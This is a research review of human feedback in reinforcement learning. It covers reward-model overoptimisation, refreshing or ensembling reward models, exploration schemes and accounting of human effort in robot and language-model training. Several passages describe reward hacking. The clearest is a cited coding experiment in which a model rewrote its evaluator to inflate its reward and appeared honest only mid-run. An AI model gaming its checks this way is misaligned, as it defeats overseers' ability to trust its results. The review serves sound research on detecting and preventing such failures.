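Training a new agent from scratch on a learned reward is a harsher test than most early-exit schemes face. GUIDE's agents continued training after the trainer left, starting close to behaviour the trainer had just rated, and the Pref-GUIDE agents kept improving for 50 minutes. But a reward that works only for the agent it was trained with has probably not captured the goal. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call such cases relearning failures and warn that researchers miss them by testing only the policy trained alongside the reward. In their experiments, how severe the failures were depended on the design of the reward model and on which behaviour the data contained.

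Training a new policy on a learned reward sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. These were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair phase had. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair phase took.

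### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Language models have let researchers measure this decline more precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labeller with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because asking people at every stage would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies on the smaller models while tracking the large model's score as the "true" reward.

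They measured how far a policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy, which is the average of the ln(π / π₀) term in the standard chatbot penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward under reinforcement learning followed

gain = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the formula was

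gain = d × (a − b d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under the first formula, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b, the gain is 0.92 at a distance of 2, peaks at 1.48 at 7.4, drops to 0.88 at 15 and is almost gone at 20. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the peak has passed.

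Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A long autonomous phase therefore moves the policy steadily towards the peak and then past it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after the extra length has stopped helping.

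Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Methods that leave out the reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A better test score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will stay accurate during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason before they score an answer. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained on them.

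Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, which is what matters most to someone deciding when to stop asking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K now stands for the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√ min(ln M, K)

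Once K exceeds about ln M, moving the agent further adds nothing and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful limit on K by only ln 10, about 2.3.

Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of many candidates. M comparisons can involve at most 2M candidates, and when there are already many, adding more improves the best one only slowly. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above.

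To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers written by the same unchanged starting model. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels and recorded the highest true reward each could reach. √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with clean labels and about 95 or 96 percent with noisy ones. For the smallest reward models, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by 40 percent.

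This is the most direct recent measurement of how far feedback collected at the start can improve a policy, but it did not involve reinforcement learning. The team selected or reweighted up to 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence from the starting model for the same gain, so ln M cannot be used to decide when to stop a training run.

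### Refreshing the reward model

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar behaviour, fresh comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues worked out how much they would help under ideal conditions. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

b × d × ln k

to the final gain. With the invented values above, one reward model used over a distance of 14.8 yields a gain of 0.91, while two models used for 7.4 each yield 2.96. The calculation assumes that every round is as productive as the first, and the team expected it to fail for large k.

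*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a larger model chose between them, and the team trained a new reward model and then a new policy. In the first round, the true reward fell steeply once KL passed about 200, and became negative, but by the fourth round it stayed positive over the same range. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every design the team tried.

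The best design trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so the fourth round's model had four times as much data as the first round's. This makes it hard to separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. A version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round, which suggests that newer data helps even when the amount stays the same. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons all collected at the start.

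Asghari and colleagues compared equal numbers of choices, and fresh choices gave clearly better results. The offline method did worse even with help that would be unavailable if human feedback really ended early. The team saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version that did best according to the simulated rater, so training past the peak did not count against the offline method.

Refreshing the reward late may not rescue a policy that has already gone wrong, so it matters when a person who leaves the training comes back to check it. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original model in every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, that policy could not recover from overoptimisation, partly because its answers had lost variety. Mixing the old and new policies' parameters worked better but failed in the worst cases. Each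 round lasted 6,000 training steps, which was long enough for serious damage. Shorter rounds that end before the peak, as the formula assumes, might not need a restart.

### Keeping the policy close to its start

A penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy is the usual defence when nobody will be available for new comparisons. Using it assumes that the starting policy is already decent and that better behaviour is similar to it. In the three-action task, a penalty weight of 0.2 leads to a policy that picks C about 6 percent of the time and earns 0.51, slightly less than before training. With a weight of 0.05, the policy picks C 91 percent of the time and earns 0.05. The stronger penalty prevents the large loss, but the learned reward for C is still too high, so training doesn't improve the policy.

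In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given distance from the initial policy, policies trained with the penalty had no higher true reward than policies trained without it. *Controllable AI* (2026) likewise notes that a KL penalty limits drift but does not fix an outdated or exploitable reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) adds that staying close to a base policy limits how much value the system can produce, and argues that an agent should do better if its designer can keep updating the reward.

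Staying close to the starting policy can be enough when that policy is good, as it was for RoboFuME's robots. A system that keeps receiving human feedback can use a looser limit. Asghari and colleagues penalised distance from a running average of the policy's recent versions, which limits how fast the policy changes but lets it move far from the original model.

### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same data with different random starting values may make different mistakes. Suppose five of them score action C at 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The average is 0.3, so the agent correctly chooses B, which scores 0.6. But if all five score C near 0.9, the average is also near 0.9 and the agent chooses C. An ensemble therefore protects the policy only from errors its members do not share.

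*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presented ensembles as a remedy, using a large reward model in place of people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preference data from people and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, which were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On one summarisation task, the mid-sized models scored 69.3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet models pretrained with different random seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

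Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, especially when the members differed from their initial training onwards. The members still shared some biases, which the policies exploited. Summarisers wrote too little when trained for factual accuracy and too much when trained for quality, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members removes independent errors, but that the policy still converges to whatever bias the members share.

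Another approach is to let the reward model use the policy's internal activations, so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes this, and describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Activations can show that a policy has started to follow a new pattern, but they contain no new judgement about whether people would like it.

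### Adding a task reward

A task reward that measures the right thing can correct a learned reward, and the error bound shows by how much. Suppose the learned ratings lie between −1 and 1, and the agent adds them to the task reward with a weight of w. Even if every rating is wrong, they change the reward by at most w per step, so the loss is at most 2w / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.98, that is 10 points when w is 0.1, and zero once w has faded to zero. GUIDE keeps w at 1, which allows a loss of up to 100 points. An episode in its maze games loses about 30 points at worst, so the bound gives no protection there.

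This remedy requires a sound task reward that the agent cannot tamper with. *Controllable AI* describes a coding experiment in which a program's execution determined the reward, but the model could rewrite the evaluator. The model tried to cheat from the start and failed, so it turned to solving the problems. It went back to cheating once doing so increased its reward more than improving its solutions further. A person who watched only the middle of the run would have seen the model solving problems without cheating and might have concluded that it was safe to leave unsupervised.

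### Exploring before anyone answers

If early data cover too little, the agent could explore widely first and ask people for feedback afterwards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that does this with a provable guarantee. The agent first learns how its environment responds to actions. It then searches for two policies whose behaviour differs most in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, runs both, and stores the results as a pair to compare. Once the agent has collected many pairs, people compare them all in one batch, and the agent trains on the resulting reward without further help.

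In the three-action task, this method would compare A with B, A with C and B with C about equally often, so C would appear in two thirds of the comparisons instead of 2 percent, and the answers would quickly correct its score.

Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as

κ²d² / ε²

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. Halving ε takes four times as many answers, but a larger environment takes no more answers if the number of features stays the same. This result is the best theoretical case for asking all the questions early.

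The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the agent can model its environment accurately before it knows the task. Also, κ grows exponentially with the largest total reward an attempt can earn. The paper offers a variant that needs fewer comparisons, in which people compare single actions, but they must judge how each action would turn out under the best possible policy. These results are all theoretical, with no experiments. The USB arm would have to seat the plug during exploration, before anyone had said that this was the goal. Zhan and colleagues mention PEBBLE as a practical example of their scheme, but PEBBLE continues to collect human feedback while the policy trains.

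### Asking again when the model is unsure

A system could also ask for more human feedback only when its reward model is uncertain. This saves effort if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and the evidence on that is mixed. Choosing questions by disagreement between reward models worked well for Asghari and colleagues but not always for Christiano and colleagues. Ibarz and colleagues abandoned the technique because it did no better than random choice in their games and slowed updates.

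*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) used disagreement among several reward models to guide the agent's practice as well. The agent earned a bonus for behaviour on which the models disagreed, so it sought out situations where earlier human feedback had left the reward uncertain. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it needed less feedback and less practice than agents with other exploration bonuses.

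If every reward model confidently gave action C a reward of 0.9, none of these methods would select it for human feedback. A random clip of the optimised policy would reveal the problem at once, because the policy would be picking C all the time. Some clips should therefore be chosen at random for human feedback, however certain the reward models appear.

New answers also help when people's own preferences change. *Controllable AI* cites a method that gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. It has a proven limit on its losses, while ordinary DPO gets worse as preferences drift. But reweighting cannot help once people stop giving feedback entirely, because no newer comparisons arrive.

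### When an early reward lasts longer

A reward learned early is more likely to stay accurate if the feedback already covers skilled behaviour. This coverage can come from demonstrations or from a trainer who keeps giving feedback until the agent succeeds regularly.

A learned reward is also more likely to stay accurate if success looks the same regardless of the agent's skill. A seated plug looks much the same after a clumsy insertion as after a skilful one, so a classifier that checks only the end result has few new situations to classify as the arm improves. A reward for walking well, by contrast, has to score every new gait. Ratings that depend on the agent's current skill, like those for the virtual dog, are even less likely to stay accurate.

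The autonomous phase should last only as long as the evidence for the reward's accuracy supports. Testing a reward over 100,000 training steps gives little evidence that it will stay accurate over a million. Training a second agent from scratch on the frozen reward is a demanding check that takes computing time but little human time, provided there is a trustworthy way to judge the result.

The most practical safeguard is for a person to periodically watch a few clips of the current policy. If a loophole shows up in one clip out of ten, the chance that it appears in none of 30 randomly chosen clips is only about 4 percent. Watching 30 short clips takes a few minutes and tests the reward on the policy's current behaviour, which early feedback cannot do.

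## Does total human effort fall, and is performance kept?

Watching a few clips takes minutes, but people may still have to do resets, mark successes and stand by after they stop giving feedback. To show that stopping feedback early saves effort, a study has to count all of this time and check that the final policy is just as good.

### An account of human time

| Item | When people do it | Effect of ending feedback early |
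|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and first labels | Before training | None, or people have to supply more |
| Engineering of thresholds, detectors and reset devices | Before training | Usually rises |
| Later ratings, comparisons and takeovers | During training | Falls |
| Resets | After each attempt | None |
| Marking success | After each attempt | None, unless a classifier does it |
| Standby | Whenever someone must stay within reach | Falls only if nobody has to reset, mark or rescue |

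The kinds of human effort that studies report most often are also the most likely to fall. Standby time is often the largest part of the total. An operator who resets a robot arm once a minute works for perhaps five seconds each time, but can't do much else in between.

### Return on human effort

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure that combines effort and performance. They studied fleets of robots that share one policy and call on a smaller group of people for help. For M people and N robots, the measure is

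return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total helping time)

averaged over training runs. The total reward covers all robots, and the helping time covers all people, whether they steer a robot or reset it. The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Apart from that 1, the formula divides the reward per robot by the helping time per person.

Suppose 100 robots complete 3,000 tasks, each worth 1 point, while ten people help for a total of 20,000 time steps. Hoque and colleagues count helping time in hundreds of steps and add 1, so the return is 0.1 × 3,000 / 201 = 1.49. If the same tasks had needed half as much helping time, the return would be 2.97.

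The formula leaves out standby time, and adding more of it can raise the result. If the employer adds ten people who never help, M / N doubles and the return rises to 2.99, although the wage bill also doubles. Dividing completed tasks by total steps on duty is simpler and avoids this problem. Over 10,000 steps, ten people are on duty for 100,000 steps in total, so the fleet completes 3 tasks per hundred steps on duty. With twenty people, the figure falls to 1.5.

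In their main experiments, Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten helpers, using trained policies as the helpers. Their allocation rule sends help first to robots that have failed and can't continue, then to robots that are uncertain what to do, and then to those likely to fail soon. Early in training, however, it leaves failed robots idle so the helpers can spend their time teaching. This rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

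The team also varied the number of helpers from 1 to 50. On two walking tasks, ten helpers gave the highest return, even though the formula favours larger groups. Twenty-five and fifty helpers had similar numbers of successes. A single helper spent all the time resetting robots, because they fell over faster than one helper could stand them up.

### One operator, several robots

UniIntervene, an automatic helper built by Deng and colleagues, reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. In an hour of training, that cuts hands-on time from about 21 minutes to about 9. But a person still has to watch for moments when the robot is unsafe or in an unfamiliar situation, so an operator with one robot spends the full 60 minutes either way.

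The saving comes when one person looks after several robots. Suppose each robot calls for help, the robots get into trouble independently, and the person can switch between them instantly. At the old rate, one person could look after two robots, and both would need help at once about 12 percent of the time. At the new rate, one person could look after four, and two or more would need help at once about 10 percent of the time. Each robot's hour of training would then take 15 minutes of the operator's time instead of 30.

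Real operators can't switch between robots instantly. If a takeover lasts ten seconds and the person first needs ten seconds to understand what went wrong, the share of time spent on each robot roughly doubles to 29 percent. One person could then look after only about two robots without frequent conflicts. Hoque and colleagues explicitly assume instant switching and perfect awareness of every robot. In their test with four real robot arms and two people, their rule beat the alternatives only by a small margin. One reason may be that people choose freely between equally good actions, so a robot that learns from them can seem uncertain when it doesn't need help.

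In Ghasemipour and colleagues' block-pushing work, one operator watched three or four robots at once, which took only 15 to 20 minutes of operator time per robot-hour. The task rarely needed the operator to step in, and a block on the floor is easy to notice.

If robots can tell when help would be useful, an operator can do other work between calls. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a policy that decides when robots exploring an area should call a person. The robot mostly sent alerts when it was likely to make little progress alone, and in those situations it sent them more often when a person was likely to be able to help. For example, a call is of little use if the robot is stuck behind a locked door and nobody has the key.

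In simulation, the learned policy did better than fixed thresholds, a scoring rule and a standard learning algorithm for repeated choices. In a study with people and a physical robot, exploration improved and the supervisors' workload fell. But participants trusted alerts from a simple threshold slightly more, probably because these came at obvious moments, such as when the robot stopped. A supervisor who doesn't trust the alerts may keep watching the robot, which would cancel much of the reduction in workload. The study covered only one exploration task.

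### Fifty trainers for one reward

Sharing can also reduce the human effort needed for a learned reward. The voting version of Pref-GUIDE, by Ji and Chen, used ten minutes of ratings from each of 50 people, or 500 minutes in total, for one maze game.

For a single agent this is a poor bargain. The agents trained for an hour in each maze game, so one person who stayed for the whole hour would have spent 60 minutes. If the same reward model could train many agents, the comparison would change:

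| Agents trained | 50 people rate once | One person stays with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 9 | 500 minutes | 540 minutes |
| 50 | 500 minutes | 3,000 minutes |

The second column holds only if new agents need no trainer of their own. Ji and Chen did not test this, because each of their agents started from a checkpoint that already included human guidance. The last column holds only if a trainer who stayed for the hour would produce an equally good agent, which nobody has tested either.

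Zhang and colleagues, who collected the original ratings, also paid each participant $20 per session. If each person attended one session, payments to the 50 participants came to $1,000, which covered ratings in all three games and a set of cognitive tests.

### What the studies compared

The table summarises the main studies. "Equal performance" means the study measured how much human effort each method needed to reach the same result.

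| Study | Human input before the handover | Input still needed afterwards | Comparison | Performance | Tests | Effort compared at equal performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GUIDE) | 10 minutes of ratings per agent | None | Reinforcement learning without people | Up to 30% higher success | 50 trainers, 100 episodes per maze checkpoint | No |
| Ji and Chen (Pref-GUIDE voting) | 10 minutes from each of 50 people | None | GUIDE's simulator, expert-written reward | Better than both in the mazes | Agents of 50 trainers | No |
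| Yang and colleagues (RoboFuME) | 100 demonstrations and under 20 failures per task | Resets every 15 to 35 attempts | The policy before practice | 76% against about 50% | Mostly 20 trials per task | No |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | 1 demonstration, recovery points, thresholds | Marking success | HIL-SERL with 20 demonstrations | 100% for both | 50 episodes per task | Training time only |
| Deng and colleagues (UniIntervene) | Earlier recorded attempts | Takeovers in 14.6% of steps, watching | HIL-SERL, with takeovers in 34.3% | 88% against 81% | 20 episodes per task | No |
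| Xu and colleagues (RLTHF) | 6–7% of the labels, in rounds | None | All labels from people | 58.1% against 55.7% of comparisons won on HH-RLHF | Answers judged by a model | Approximately, for labels |
| Huang and colleagues (self-labelling) | 15% of the reward labels | None | All labels from people | 69.0% against 69.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF | 3 language models | Approximately, for labels |
| Hoque and colleagues (Fleet-DAgger) | 5,000 recorded actions | Teaching and resets | The same human time spent on extra demonstrations | 771 successes against 0 on a humanoid task | 3 runs with 100 simulated robots | No, performance at equal effort |

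The evidence that total effort falls is strongest for labels, but both language-model studies used more human judgements than their headline percentages suggest. GUIDE's main comparison shows only that ten minutes of feedback can be better than none.

Among the robot studies, AutoSERL comes closest to a fair comparison, because Liu and colleagues trained both AutoSERL and HIL-SERL until each succeeded in all 50 test episodes. Over six tasks, AutoSERL needed 154 minutes of training in total and HIL-SERL needed 237. But a person marked the successes by hand, and each attempt ended as soon as it succeeded, so someone probably had to be present. If one person attended every minute of training, AutoSERL saved 83 minutes of human time, or 35 percent, plus the time it would have taken to record 19 more demonstrations per task. A reliable success detector could save most of the remaining 154 minutes.

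The small number of test episodes limits confidence that performance was kept. UniIntervene's 88 percent and HIL-SERL's 81 percent each rest on 100 episodes over five tasks. If the episodes are treated as independent, UniIntervene's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower than HIL-SERL's to 17 points higher. Even a method that succeeds in all 50 of its test episodes could have a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent.

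Fewer interventions may also come with worse performance. Deng and colleagues tested an older automatic helper that predicts failures and tries to recover from them. It lowered the intervention rate from 34.3 to 24.6 percent, but the success rate also fell, from 81 to 77 percent. That drop is small enough to be chance. But the helper detected failures poorly in tasks where they are hard to see, such as inserting a memory module. Success on that task fell from 85 to 75 percent.

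None of these studies compares ending human help early with continuing it for the same training time. Hoque and colleagues did compare early and continuing help using similar amounts of human time. One group of robots received all its teaching as demonstrations before training began, while the other received help during training when the allocation rule assigned it. In a later test without further teaching, the robots that had received continuing help completed 257 episodes of a four-legged walking task, compared with 33 for the early group. On a cube-turning task with a robot hand, they reached the goal 6,033 times, compared with 70.

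These large gaps are not conclusive evidence against ending human help early. The robots learned only by imitation, so the early group could not improve through reinforcement learning after its teaching ended, and that improvement is the main purpose of autonomous fine-tuning. Continuing help also did not always remove the need for people. In the same test, the humanoid robots with the better policy still fell 289 times, and each fall required a reset.

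For language models, Xu and colleagues got better results from several rounds of labelling than from one. Splitting the work into still smaller batches brought no clear benefit, so they recommend about two rounds. If this holds for other kinds of feedback, a person who returns once to give more feedback could provide much of the benefit of staying throughout training.

Researchers could compare having people leave early with having them stay by setting a target, such as 95 percent success without help, and counting every minute people spend until each group reaches it. They would also need to report robot time. Leaving early might take 20 minutes of human time and three hours of robot practice, while staying might take 50 minutes of each. A laboratory with one expensive robot could reasonably prefer to have the person stay.

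### Resets and unattended practice

Simulators reset themselves without human help, so simulated experiments can leave out a large part of the human work a real robot would need. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that software usually resets a simulated task every 100 to 1,000 steps. If a real arm acts ten times a second and each attempt lasts 200 steps, an hour of practice includes 180 attempts. At five seconds per reset, a person spends 15 minutes putting things back. If the arm needed a reset only every 200,000 steps, the person would have to do this about once every five and a half hours of practice.

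Sharma and colleagues tested how well agents learn under such conditions. A simulated running robot did much worse with rare resets, but a small change to how it updated its value estimates largely solved the problem. The same change did not help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target. The runner can keep improving by continuing to run, but the fish has to leave the target before it can practise reaching it again.

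They then tried several methods on harder tasks, with resets about a thousand times less frequent than usual. For moving a mug around a table, the best of these methods succeeded in 98 percent of tests, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training with frequent resets. For closing a door, both reached 100 percent. For inserting a peg, ordinary training reached 100 percent, but the best method with rare resets reached only 2 percent. The peg tended to get stuck around the box it was supposed to enter, so the robot spent its practice in unhelpful positions.

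These results are for 2021 algorithms, and robots have since learned insertion tasks in under ten minutes with demonstrations, corrections and resets. But the results show that removing resets can change whether a robot learns at all, so a low intervention rate in an experiment with frequent resets is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in unattended practice.

Policies trained with rare resets also coped better with varied starting positions. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions spread over the whole table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its performance, while two policies trained with rare resets lost 2 and 14.3 percent. Those two had already practised from many positions, because nobody had put the mug back in the same place each time. Sharma and colleagues still accept that some human supervision may be worthwhile if it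 shortens training.

Most of the studies in the table give less evidence about changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE's agents under conditions the agents had not trained in. The comparison of AutoSERL with HIL-SERL used only fixed starting positions.

### Work that moves to engineers and model providers

An automatic helper saves the operator's time, but someone has to build it. AutoSERL requires an engineer to choose recovery points and thresholds. When Liu and colleagues raised or lowered either of two distance thresholds, the robot learned plug insertion less well. They used the same values for all six tasks, which limits tuning, but an engineer still has to find values that work.

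If an engineer spends ten hours on such a helper and it saves an operator 50 minutes per hour of training, it recovers those ten hours after 12 hours of training, or 90 runs of AutoSERL's eight-minute USB task. The helper would save time overall in a factory that trains hundreds of insertion tasks, but would take more time than it saves in a laboratory that trains three.

UniIntervene depends on earlier recordings. Deng and colleagues selected its recovery examples from between about 3,600 and 40,700 candidate segments per task, but do not report how long people spent collecting the recordings and resetting the scene. The system also builds on several large pretrained models, and intervention rates leave out the work of developing those models and preparing their data. That work is shared across many users, so attributing all of it to one robot would be misleading. But a new task may need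 new recordings, so the work of collecting them may not be shared in the same way.

RLTHF's users also have to write instructions and examples for GPT-4o, and people check a small sample of its labels to make sure they broadly follow them. Xu and colleagues note that privacy rules may allow only a customer's own specialists to see the data. If a specialist costs ten times as much per label as an ordinary contractor, having specialists label 6 percent of the data costs 60 percent as much as having contractors label all of it.

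### Fatigue and differences between trainers

Long sessions might also lower the quality of feedback, which would strengthen the case for ending it early. Ji and Chen say that fatigue and lapses of attention add noise to ratings. Liu and colleagues give fatigue and inconsistent reaction times as reasons to replace operators, and Hoque and colleagues make a similar point about people who supervise fleets. None of these studies measured how feedback changed as people got tired.

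GUIDE's data are unsuitable for studying fatigue in long sessions because its participants gave ten minutes of feedback per game, with breaks between games. A lower rating late in a session could also mean that the trainer now expects more. A better test would ask people to compare the same pairs of clips at the start and end of an hour, with new pairs mixed in. If answers given close together contradicted each other more often near the end, fatigue would be a more likely explanation than a change in standards.

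There is better evidence that trainers differ. Zhang and colleagues gave all 50 participants six short tests, including ones on reaction time, predicting a ball's movement and recognising a maze from a video. Two tests of spatial reasoning, in which people mentally rotated shapes or fitted them together, best predicted how well a person's agents performed. Screening trainers with such tests could therefore save feedback time, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would save more time than the screening takes.

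Voting may make screening unnecessary. Ji and Chen counted how often each trainer's reward model was on the winning side when the 50 models compared clips. The 15 trainers with the lowest test scores, 30 percent of the group, had models that supplied 29 to 30 percent of the winning votes. The models of the 15 with the highest scores supplied 30 to 31 percent. So the weaker trainers' models agreed with the majority almost as often as the others did, even though ratings from any one of these trainers were a less reliable basis for training an agent.
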